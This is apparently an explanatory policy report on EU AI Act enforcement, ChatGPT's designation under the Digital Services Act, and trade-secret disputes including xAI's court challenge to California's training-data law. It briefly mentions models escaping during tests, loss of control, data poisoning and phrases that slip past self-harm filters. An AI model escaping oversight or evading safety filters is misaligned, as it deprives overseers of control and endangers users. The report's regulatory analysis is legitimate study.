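The Office had over 140 employees before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, that suit the August questions well.

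The size of the safety unit is less reassuring. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under it. With 40 people, the unit would have eight per company if there were 5, and fewer than three if there were 15. The same people also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the unit's size. The Office also now enforces the Act for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms.

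The AI Office can get outside help. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser on subjects including model testing. Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise on evaluation methods and on which models belong in the stricter tier. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can also request information and formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and that such an alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European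 Commission.

Some of the panel's best-qualified members have ties to the companies' evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, whose tests appear in OpenAI's system card. Few people know better what a thorough test looks like, but he should not judge whether OpenAI gave Apollo enough access. The regulation, reproduced on EUR-Lex, requires panel members to make public declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see such conflicts.

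The Office can check some answers more easily than others. It can ask evaluators how much access they had, and it can test claims about refusals on the model itself. Protection against theft is much harder to verify because Article 92 gives the Office access to a model but does not mention visits to the data centre where the model runs. To check locks, guards and staff permissions, the Office has to rely on documents, reports by outside security reviewers, or information from someone who works there.

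### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office has three channels through which outsiders and insiders can alert it to violations:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on a model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Complaint Tool | Anyone with grounds for a complaint | Breaches involving AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
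| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Breaches by providers of models or supervised systems | Yes, if they wish |

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the Complaint Tool as open to consumers, companies and public interest organisations. But the tool covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a model's own developer offers, whereas the reporting duties apply to models. A newspaper that believes a provider's training summary is false fits neither complaint channel well, because it isn't a downstream provider and its complaint isn't about a system. It could still write to the Office, but a channel for rightsholders would be a simple improvement, since the summary exists largely for them.

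The Whistleblower Tool is the best suited to checking answers about safety because it is meant for insiders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use the tool. Its website also has a secure inbox, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. If the inbox works as such systems usually do, the Office can ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning their names.

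The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection for people who use it began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes. For about eight months, employers could retaliate against them more easily. Even now, an employee in San Francisco probably has to rely mainly on California law. Anonymity also protects employees less than it seems to when only five people in a company could have known a particular fact.

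### Reasons for doubt and for hope

A request for information produces another statement by the company under scrutiny. The groups behind the open letter that Uuk summarises therefore want the Commission to follow up with every other measure the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The legal experts in Soares's article question how far the Office's powers extend when a model escapes during a test, and the Act's research exemption may protect the companies in those cases. Christoph warned before enforcement began that the exercise could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains no useful safety information.

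The best reason for optimism also comes from Christoph, who believes that early enforcement of the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, had an effect even without fines. Platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality changed their approach, in his view, when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office is keeping a similar pace. It sent its first requests after three weeks, and if it opens proceedings in December or January, that will be after four to six months.

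The comparison is imperfect, as Christoph acknowledges, because the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and could draw on years of experience in competition law. It could also often check a platform's answers against what was publicly visible on it. The AI Office has more need to test the answers it receives, because it is asking about research systems and stored model weights that nobody outside the company can see.

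The hopeful view is reasonable for the copyright requests, where publication is easy to verify and the number of summaries has doubled. For safety, the evidence so far supports the sceptics more, because no evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. The Office could make every company expect that any sentence it wrote might be checked by picking just one claim from each company's reply and testing it against the model.

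The Office could also publish its questions. The public knows the August questions mainly from Virkkunen's interviews and speeches. The answers are confidential, but a blank questionnaire contains no company's secrets. Smaller developers could use it to prepare, and researchers could judge whether the Office is asking about the right risks.

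## ChatGPT's further reporting duties under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act regulates the models behind ChatGPT. From January 2027, OpenAI must also report on ChatGPT as a service under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that until then included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

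The Commission relied on OpenAI's count of 159.1 million monthly EU users, which covers only ChatGPT's search function. The newest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up 54% from 120.4 million a year earlier. The number of users was never in doubt, but it was less clear whether a chatbot is a search engine.

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets the definition because it can search the web to answer a prompt. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading, as it says a chatbot that searches the web and merges the results into a single answer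 could be a search engine.

Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, raises a serious objection in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The DSA was written for intermediaries, which carry other people's content and stay broadly neutral towards it, but ChatGPT writes its own answers. Tobias Mast, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable but expects some of the DSA's provisions to fit chatbots badly.

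### What OpenAI owes from January 2027

The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while press reports give dates from the end of December to the end of January.

By then OpenAI must have assessed the systemic risks that come from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use. It must repeat the assessment every year and before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May (2026) expect the pre-launch assessments to be particularly demanding for AI companies, which change their models and features much faster than older platforms. A feature that lets ChatGPT remember years of a teenager's conversations would probably need its own assessment, but it is less clear whether every new model would.

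OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Bassini suggests the Commission could require an emergency mechanism for users in immediate danger.

An independent auditor checks once a year whether OpenAI has met its duties. The audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit has caught every false statement or omission. The AI Act requires no such audit of general-purpose models. The outside evaluators in the Code of Practice test a model's abilities and safeguards, not the provider's compliance with the law.

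The Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks or judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) lets a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, collect publicly accessible data from the service.

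The second route will probably give researchers less data from ChatGPT than from a social network, because most conversations are private. The first route can be slow. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them. OpenAI can also invoke safeguards for trade secrets. Still, the AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right to a provider's internal data.

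Because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August, OpenAI must also keep a public archive of them. For each advertisement, OpenAI must record the content, the advertiser, the period in which it ran, the targeting and the number of people reached.

### What becomes public, and when

Article 42 of the DSA governs publication. If the duties begin in early January 2027, the calendar looks like this:

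| Date | Document | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | First risk assessment | No, though the Commission encourages it |
| March 2027, then every six months | Transparency report on content moderation | Yes |
| January 2028 | Second risk assessment; first audit report | Not yet |
| By April 2028 | Second risk assessment, measures taken, audit report and OpenAI's response to the audit | Yes, with redactions |

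The delay arises because the DSA ties publication to the audit. According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, the first audit report is due a year after the duties begin, and the provider then has up to three months after receiving it to publish the full set of reports. That set includes the current year's risk assessment, so the public can compare the company's account with the auditor's findings. OpenAI's first assessment goes to the Commission and to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and may never become public.

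The transparency reports will appear much sooner, but they mainly contain counts of orders from authorities, complaints about illegal content, and the company's own moderation decisions. They are unlikely to show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice.

OpenAI may remove information from the published documents on four grounds: if it is confidential, if it would create serious security weaknesses, if it would undermine public security, or if it would harm users. It must send the regulators the complete version and justify every redaction. For information to count as confidential, it must meet three conditions:

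- only a limited number of people know it
- disclosure could cause someone serious harm
- the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing

Suppose OpenAI wants to redact the share of conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly to a suicidal user. Few people know the figure, and publishing it could hurt the company, but the third condition is an obstacle because the public has an obvious interest in the number and a company's wish to avoid embarrassment deserves little protection. OpenAI could, however, remove a description of the exact phrases that get past the self-harm filter, because publishing it might harm users.

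The Commission checks the redactions and the justifications for them, which the public does not see, and may treat unjustified redactions as a breach of the DSA. This is much stricter than the Code of Practice, which does not require signatories to give reasons for what they remove from their published summaries.

The Commission is unlikely to release the unpublished assessment on request. In September 2023 someone requested the one that X had submitted. The Commission refused because the document had become part of an investigation into X, and the applicant complained to the European Ombudsman. X published its report in November 2024. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also defended keeping such assessments secret before publication in general, arguing that early disclosure could disturb the auditors' work and discourage companies from including sensitive information.

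The second argument has some force, because companies do write more cautiously for the public. But they already know they must publish later assessments, so permanently exempting the first one from publication does little to encourage candour. The Commission could have asked companies to publish the first assessment alongside the second.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers from what the most advanced models can do, while the DSA uses it to mean the effects of a very widely used service on people and public life.

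| | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider assesses | A model | A service, its related systems and its use |
| Entry to the strictest tier | 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation | 45 million monthly EU users and designation |
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and minors |
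| Main report | Model Report, under the Code | Yearly risk assessment |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

A service can be risky in the DSA's sense but not the AI Act's, or the reverse. Because access to Claude Mythos 5.2 is restricted, it could have far too few users to meet the DSA's threshold and still be among the most dangerous models in the AI Act's sense. A small model in a popular app might be useless to a hacker but give millions of voters the wrong election date.

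ChatGPT's DSA assessment should cover matters that Model Reports mostly leave out. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*, citing the German broadcaster DW, mentions invented citations, election misinformation, harmful advice and mental health conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine add media pluralism, which the DSA explicitly names. OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, and how this affects the publishers whose work it summarises.

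Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, compare ChatGPT's risks with those of social networks and search engines. ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to spread a harmful text, but it can write a new one for each user, adapted to what that person wants and understands. They class help with phishing and with designing biological threats as risks to public security under the DSA. The AI Act's safety rules also cover these dangers.

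### A model inside a service that the DSA already covers

Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with models built into a very large platform or search engine. These models fall under the DSA's risk management rules, so their providers are presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

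The recital is meant to spare companies from assessing the same risk twice. If OpenAI has already examined how ChatGPT could mislead voters under the DSA, the AI Office has little reason to demand a second study. The recital fits most naturally where a company adds a model to an existing service, as X did with Grok, whereas ChatGPT was built around its models from the start.

OpenAI would have a weak case if it used the recital to argue that its DSA assessment replaces much of its safety work under the AI Act. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a danger well outside what the DSA's drafters had in mind for search engines. It also sells its models to other companies, whose products are not part of ChatGPT. Some AI Act duties, such as publishing a training summary or protecting a model's weights from theft, have no counterpart in the DSA. A recital only helps to interpret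 the law, and Article 55 contains no exemption for providers that have done a DSA assessment.

The presumption could still matter for harmful manipulation, where the two laws overlap substantially. It also means that the more broadly regulators read "public security" in the DSA, the more easily a provider can claim that the DSA already covers its model's dangers. The Commission could prevent this by stating that a DSA assessment replaces work under the AI Act only where it includes equivalent tests of the model.

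### What earlier platforms' assessments revealed

The first companies covered by these rules assessed their risks in 2023 and published the first batch of reports in late November 2024. DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) welcomed the insight into how platforms identify and reduce risks, but its early reading raised doubts about the reports' timing, completeness, format and transparency. It was unclear which year's report to publish, and the Commission told providers that had released only the previous year's assessment to publish the current one too. The Commission issued its guidance on redactions on 27 November 2024, the day X published its report, which was too late to shape the first batch.

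Regulators have since used such material in an official overview of systemic risks. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the 48-page document found that the platforms generally manage these risks effectively, but it relies on the platforms' own data, so this finding is weak evidence. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* lists mental health, the protection of minors and generative AI among the overview's themes, which gives OpenAI some indication of what regulators expect.

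In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to adequately assess the risks from illegal products on its site. The decision came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation. At the same pace, a decision on a poor first assessment by OpenAI would come in August 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models covered in that assessment several times.

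OpenAI's first published assessment will probably show which risks the company considers important and which safeguards it chooses to highlight. It may not include failure rates or enough detail to compare ChatGPT with Google Search. The audit report published with it may reveal more, since OpenAI will not have written it.

### Search alone, or the whole chatbot

How much these documents reveal depends on which parts of ChatGPT they cover. OpenAI's statement on the designation, in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, refers to "ChatGPT search" as the search service. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without separating its functions, and claims the power to investigate "any related system". MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would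 leave gaps.

Precedent gives OpenAI some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. The Commission also based WhatsApp's designation on the users of its public Channels. Similarly, the user count behind ChatGPT's designation covers only search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 may support the wider reading, because it requires a provider to assess its service "and its related systems", which could include the chat function. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is also partly an online platform, because users can build and publish their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. The Commission has not adopted that view, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs.

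The wider reading is more convincing for the chat function. Snapchat's users know whether they are posting publicly or writing to a friend, but in ChatGPT the model often determines whether to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. If two people asked whether they could safely stop taking a medicine, the narrow reading would require OpenAI to assess the risk from an answer based on a web search, but not from one the model produced without searching. OpenAI could also leave out long, intimate conversations in which ChatGPT never searches, even though the Commission's notice expressly includes users' mental well-being among the risks to assess.

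OpenAI will have to choose an interpretation when it completes its assessment in January. Only the regulators will know which one it chose unless OpenAI voluntarily publishes the assessment.

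## Trade secrets, and xAI's court challenge to a disclosure law

Most of what providers submit under the AI Act stays with the regulator, and OpenAI's first DSA assessment may too. Article 53(7) places technical documentation under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, and Article 55(3) does the same for information about systemic-risk models. *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets and other business information, including source code, as well as public and national security, which *Recital 167* also lists as a separate interest.

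Article 78 binds the authorities, not the providers. OpenAI could publish a complete Model Report, but the AI Office couldn't simply publish it on OpenAI's behalf. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, and links it to the EU's principle of proportionality. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the information is sensitive, but much of a safety report may not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

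### What counts as a trade secret

Directive 2016/943, the EU's law on trade secrets, protects information that meets three conditions:

- people who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

A combination of well-known parts can qualify as a trade secret. Developers know about Common Crawl and Wikipedia, but the exact proportions in which a company mixes them with other sources may still be secret. Marking a page "confidential" helps only with the third condition. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that companies can obstruct transparency under the Act's rules for high-risk systems by claiming secrecy for basic functions.

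The protection is also weaker than a patent, because competitors may use the same information if they discover it independently or work it out from a product they bought. The directive leaves intact any EU law that requires disclosure in the public interest, so a provider cannot use it to withhold a training summary altogether. The directive's Article 5 requires courts to reject claims against someone who revealed a secret while exercising freedom of expression, or who exposed wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An engineer who told a newspaper that her employer had hidden a failed safety test could rely on this article. Article 78 of the AI Act refers to the same exceptions, but it is unclear whether they would ever allow the AI Office itself to publish a company's secret.

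### Asking the Commission for a document

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents the right to access documents that EU institutions hold, including those they received from companies. The Commission must normally reply to a request within 15 working days. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

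The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The exception for public security has no such override. If the Commission withheld a description of a model's filters because competitors might copy them, an applicant could argue that the public's need to know matters more, but if the reason was that attackers might use the description, the applicant could only dispute that the danger exists. The Commission must still release any parts of a document that no exception covers.

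As of early December 2026, no request for a Model Report, a Framework or an incident report appears to be public, and neither does any decision on such a request. The closest precedent is the Commission's refusal to release X's first DSA risk assessment.

Court cases from other fields suggest how a dispute might go. In 2019 the General Court annulled a refusal by the EU's food safety agency to release studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The applicants had an advantage because EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. It has no such presumption for AI, so an applicant would have to show why the public needs the particular information. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed the EU's medicines agency to release a clinical study report over the manufacturer's objections, because the company had not explained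 specifically how disclosure would harm it. In competition cases, however, the courts let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential. If they treated the AI Office's files the same way, requests for safety reports would rarely succeed.

### What California's AB 2013 requires

No court has yet ruled on whether the AI Act's disclosure rules expose trade secrets. The closest case is xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models or trade secrets.

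The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's twelve topics, most of which have a counterpart in the EU's training summary:

| Subject | AB 2013 | EU training summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of datasets | Names of large public datasets; top 10% of crawled domains; no licensors |
| Amount | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Three broad bands per type of data |
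| Licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders |
| Personal data | Whether the datasets include any | Whether it used data from users, and from which services |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Measures against illegal content |
| Dates | Period of collection; date of first use | Latest date of collection; dates of crawling |
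| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Type, and names of the models that generated it, if on the market |

The EU requires much more detail than California on web data, but California's question about data cleaning is broader and bears on systemic risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports California's law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. Unlike the EU summary, California's would arguably have to mention such a removal.

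Companies have interpreted the law as requiring little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and states that collection began around 2018. An illustrator could not use the disclosure to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing.

### xAI's arguments

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and published a short disclosure of its own the next day. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

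xAI's property argument rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The company claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. For example, it says many developers looking for legal data would think of court websites, but one that also found a less obvious source could train a better model, and competitors would use that source as soon as they learned its name. xAI says it protects its data with measures that include confidentiality agreements and limits on access by role and time. It argues that forced publication takes the whole of a trade secret, because a trade secret consists of the power to exclude others.

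Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any real trade secret. A developer that has invented a new way of filtering data can say that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has successfully argued that a disclosure rule takes a trade secret outright. xAI's alternative argument, that the rule interferes with its property so severely that it amounts to a taking, is more conventional. That argument depends partly on whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret, which Hattingh doubts because the industry is new and regulation was foreseeable.

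The Supreme Court's leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), also depended on the company's expectations. Monsanto had a claim for pesticide data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules.

xAI's argument about speech is that the First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. AB 2013 compels a developer to publish statements on a subject the state has chosen. xAI adds that customers want to know how well a model performs, not what went into it, so the only readers who would benefit are competitors. It also argues that the law is too vague, since it defines neither "dataset" nor how high-level a summary must be.

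### The ruling of March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for central California denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. To get this early order, a company must show that it will probably win its case. The judge therefore decided only that xAI had not shown enough to suspend AB 2013, not that the law is constitutional.

The judge found xAI's property claims too general. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that it used any dataset its competitors lacked, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than theirs, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".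 It was hard for xAI to be more specific, because describing a secret in a public lawsuit can destroy it, but courts can accept sealed filings that only the judge and the other side's lawyers may read.

The argument about speech came closer to succeeding. Its outcome depends largely on which of three tests applies:

| Test | What must be true for the law to survive | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|
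| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI wants this test |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| Review of factual disclosures (*Zauderer*) | The required facts are uncontroversial, and the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | Supporters of the law want it |

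*Zauderer* is the more lenient of the last two, though PPC Land calls it the stricter. Judge Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because he considered the summaries commercial speech, which helps people choose between products. His example was a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's excerpts show that he thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, since the trial might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands more than it needs to. He found the vagueness argument premature and observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

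### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its main complaint. The judge had accepted that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient reason to compel speech, xAI argues, but had let the law stand because California might find a better reason later. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

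Several groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summary to the ingredient list on a food package. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues for a relaxed standard of review for laws that provide accurate information about products.

The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the list of twelve topics is open-ended. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. The lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, but the duty to publish remains in force.

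The court's reasoning may matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, could also endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer because they concern catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets. The exemption would help those laws against a claim about property, but much less against a ruling that the state may hardly ever compel a company to describe its product.

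### What carries over to the EU

American and European law define a trade secret in nearly the same way, and courts in both places have required companies to be specific when they claim one. The medicines manufacturer lost in 2020 for much the same reason that xAI lost in March. A provider that wants to keep part of its training summary or Model Report secret will therefore probably have to identify the passage, how a competitor would be likely to use it, and the harm that would result.

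Disclosure in Europe can also weaken a trade secret claim in California, because published information is no longer secret anywhere. xAI has published an EU training summary for Grok without the list of crawled domains that the template requires. If it added the list, it would struggle to keep claiming in court that those sources were secret.

The First Amendment does not apply in the EU. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, property and the freedom to conduct a business, but the EU may limit all three if the limits are proportionate. In 2016 the Court of Justice upheld health warnings that cover 65% of a cigarette packet, a far heavier burden on a company's speech than a summary of datasets. The AI Act also does more than AB 2013 to protect trade secrets. Under Recital 107, the Commission should take them into account in the training summary, and providers give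 the more sensitive details only to the AI Office.

The lawsuit could still affect what Europeans know. If American courts went on to strike down SB 53, companies could publish shorter system cards, and no EU rule would require them to publish what they left out.

### The best reasons for secrecy

The main commercial reason for secrecy is to prevent imitation. Developers spend large sums finding out which data and training methods work, and a competitor that could read the results would save most of that cost. If every discovery became public immediately, companies would have less reason to invest in research. This argument is strongest for precise methods and weak for facts that competitors already know or could not use.

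Companies also fear lawsuits, because naming a collection of pirated books in a training summary would invite a claim from every author in it. Avoiding those claims is a financial interest, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, since the summary exists partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The directive's second condition requires that information have commercial value because it is secret, which doesn't clearly cover information that is valuable only because hiding it avoids liability.

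Security is a different reason for withholding information than trade secrecy, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company. An attacker who knows which phrases trigger a filter can avoid them, and a thief who knows where a company stores its model weights can target that location. These risks would exist even if the provider were a nonprofit with no competitors.

Companies may also be more candid in a confidential report. A safety team can tell the AI Office that it doesn't understand a test result without worrying about press coverage. This argument is strongest for doubts, near misses and early warnings, which a company can easily leave out. It is weaker for hard facts such as training compute, because the threat of a fine already gives companies a reason to report them correctly.

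Companies tend to group commercial and security reasons for withholding information under a word such as "sensitive", and Measure 10.2 of the Code allows signatories to remove both kinds of information from their public summaries. The difference matters because commercial value usually fades as competitors catch up, whereas a security risk lasts until the company fixes the weakness. Requiring companies to label each redaction as commercial or security would be a simple improvement.

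### The best reasons for disclosure

Outside experts find mistakes that a company and its regulator miss. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a brief that lists benchmark contamination among the problems that undisclosed training data can conceal. Contamination means that the questions of a test were in the training data, so the model may have learned the answers in advance. Suppose a safety test contains 200 harmful requests, and half of them were in the training data together with a refusal. The model refuses all of those and 80% of the rest:

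0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%

The model appears to fail one request in ten, but it fails one in five requests it has not seen before. A researcher who knew that the dataset included the test could discover this. The AI Office could too, if it thought to compare the two documents, but it has far fewer people than the research community.

Hattingh adds that nobody can know in advance which facts will matter. Consumers have sometimes learned that an ingredient was toxic only years after it appeared on the label, and a published list lets people look back. Published information also helps people enforce their rights, because authors and users can't object to a use they don't know about. A confidential report to the AI Office does little to help them, since the Office does not bring copyright claims on anyone's behalf.

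Disclosure is valuable because it lets people base their trust in a company on evidence and check whether the AI Office is doing its job. Public trust is a weaker argument for disclosure than it first appears, because disclosure can lower trust, and sometimes should.

### The test applied to four items

The table applies the directive's three conditions and adds the security reason, which does not depend on them:

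| Item | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable steps taken? | Security reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | The exact figure, to some extent | Usually | Hardly any |
| Dataset names | Only unusual sources | Only unusual sources | Varies | Small |
| Dangerous-capability results | Partly; many are public | Doubtful | Usually, for unpublished results | Strong for detailed outputs, weak for scores |
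| Details of safeguards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong |

Competitors can learn how efficient a developer is from an exact compute figure. If one company needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and learned that a rival had built an equally good one with 2 × 10^25, it would know that it was possible to use a third of the compute, and that it was worth finding out how. Disclosing only a band from 10^25 to 10^26 would hide the difference and still show that both models belong to the stricter tier. The exact figure could therefore pass the test, though the band probably would not.

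Whether a dataset's name is a trade secret depends on the dataset. A provider gains nothing from hiding its use of Common Crawl, since everyone already assumes it. An archive that only one developer has thought to use may well be a trade secret, and so may the full combination of sources. Disclosure also carries a security risk, because an attacker who knows the sources could plant harmful material in them, which is called data poisoning. But Hattingh points out that outsiders need to know the sources to assess that danger.

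A competitor cannot learn how to build a model from its score on a test of hacking or biology. Publishing a bad score may cost the company customers, but because of what they learn about the product, not because a rival uses the information. A court could still take a broader view of trade secrets, because a recital of the directive refers to a company's "business or financial interests". Some detailed outputs, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more dangerous, should be withheld for security reasons whether or not they have commercial value.

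The case for secrecy is strongest for safeguards, mainly because attackers would study the details. A competitor might also copy a well-designed filter, although everyone else would benefit if more companies had one. Companies can still disclose how often a safeguard fails without showing anyone how to make it fail.

The choice of audience changes who benefits:

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | AI Office only |
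|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anyone can identify the models in the stricter tier; rivals learn about efficiency from exact figures | Researchers can follow trends; rivals learn little | The Office can check the classification; others rely on estimates |
| Dataset names | Authors and customers gain; the provider may lose unusual sources and face lawsuits | Researchers can look for bias and contamination; most authors gain little | The provider is safest; authors lose most |
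| Dangerous-capability results | Security teams can prepare; the provider may lose customers; attackers could use detailed outputs | Experts can challenge weak tests | The provider avoids bad publicity; errors are more likely to survive |
| Details of safeguards | Attackers gain and users lose | Testers can find weaknesses before attackers do | Fewest leaks, but also the fewest people looking for flaws |

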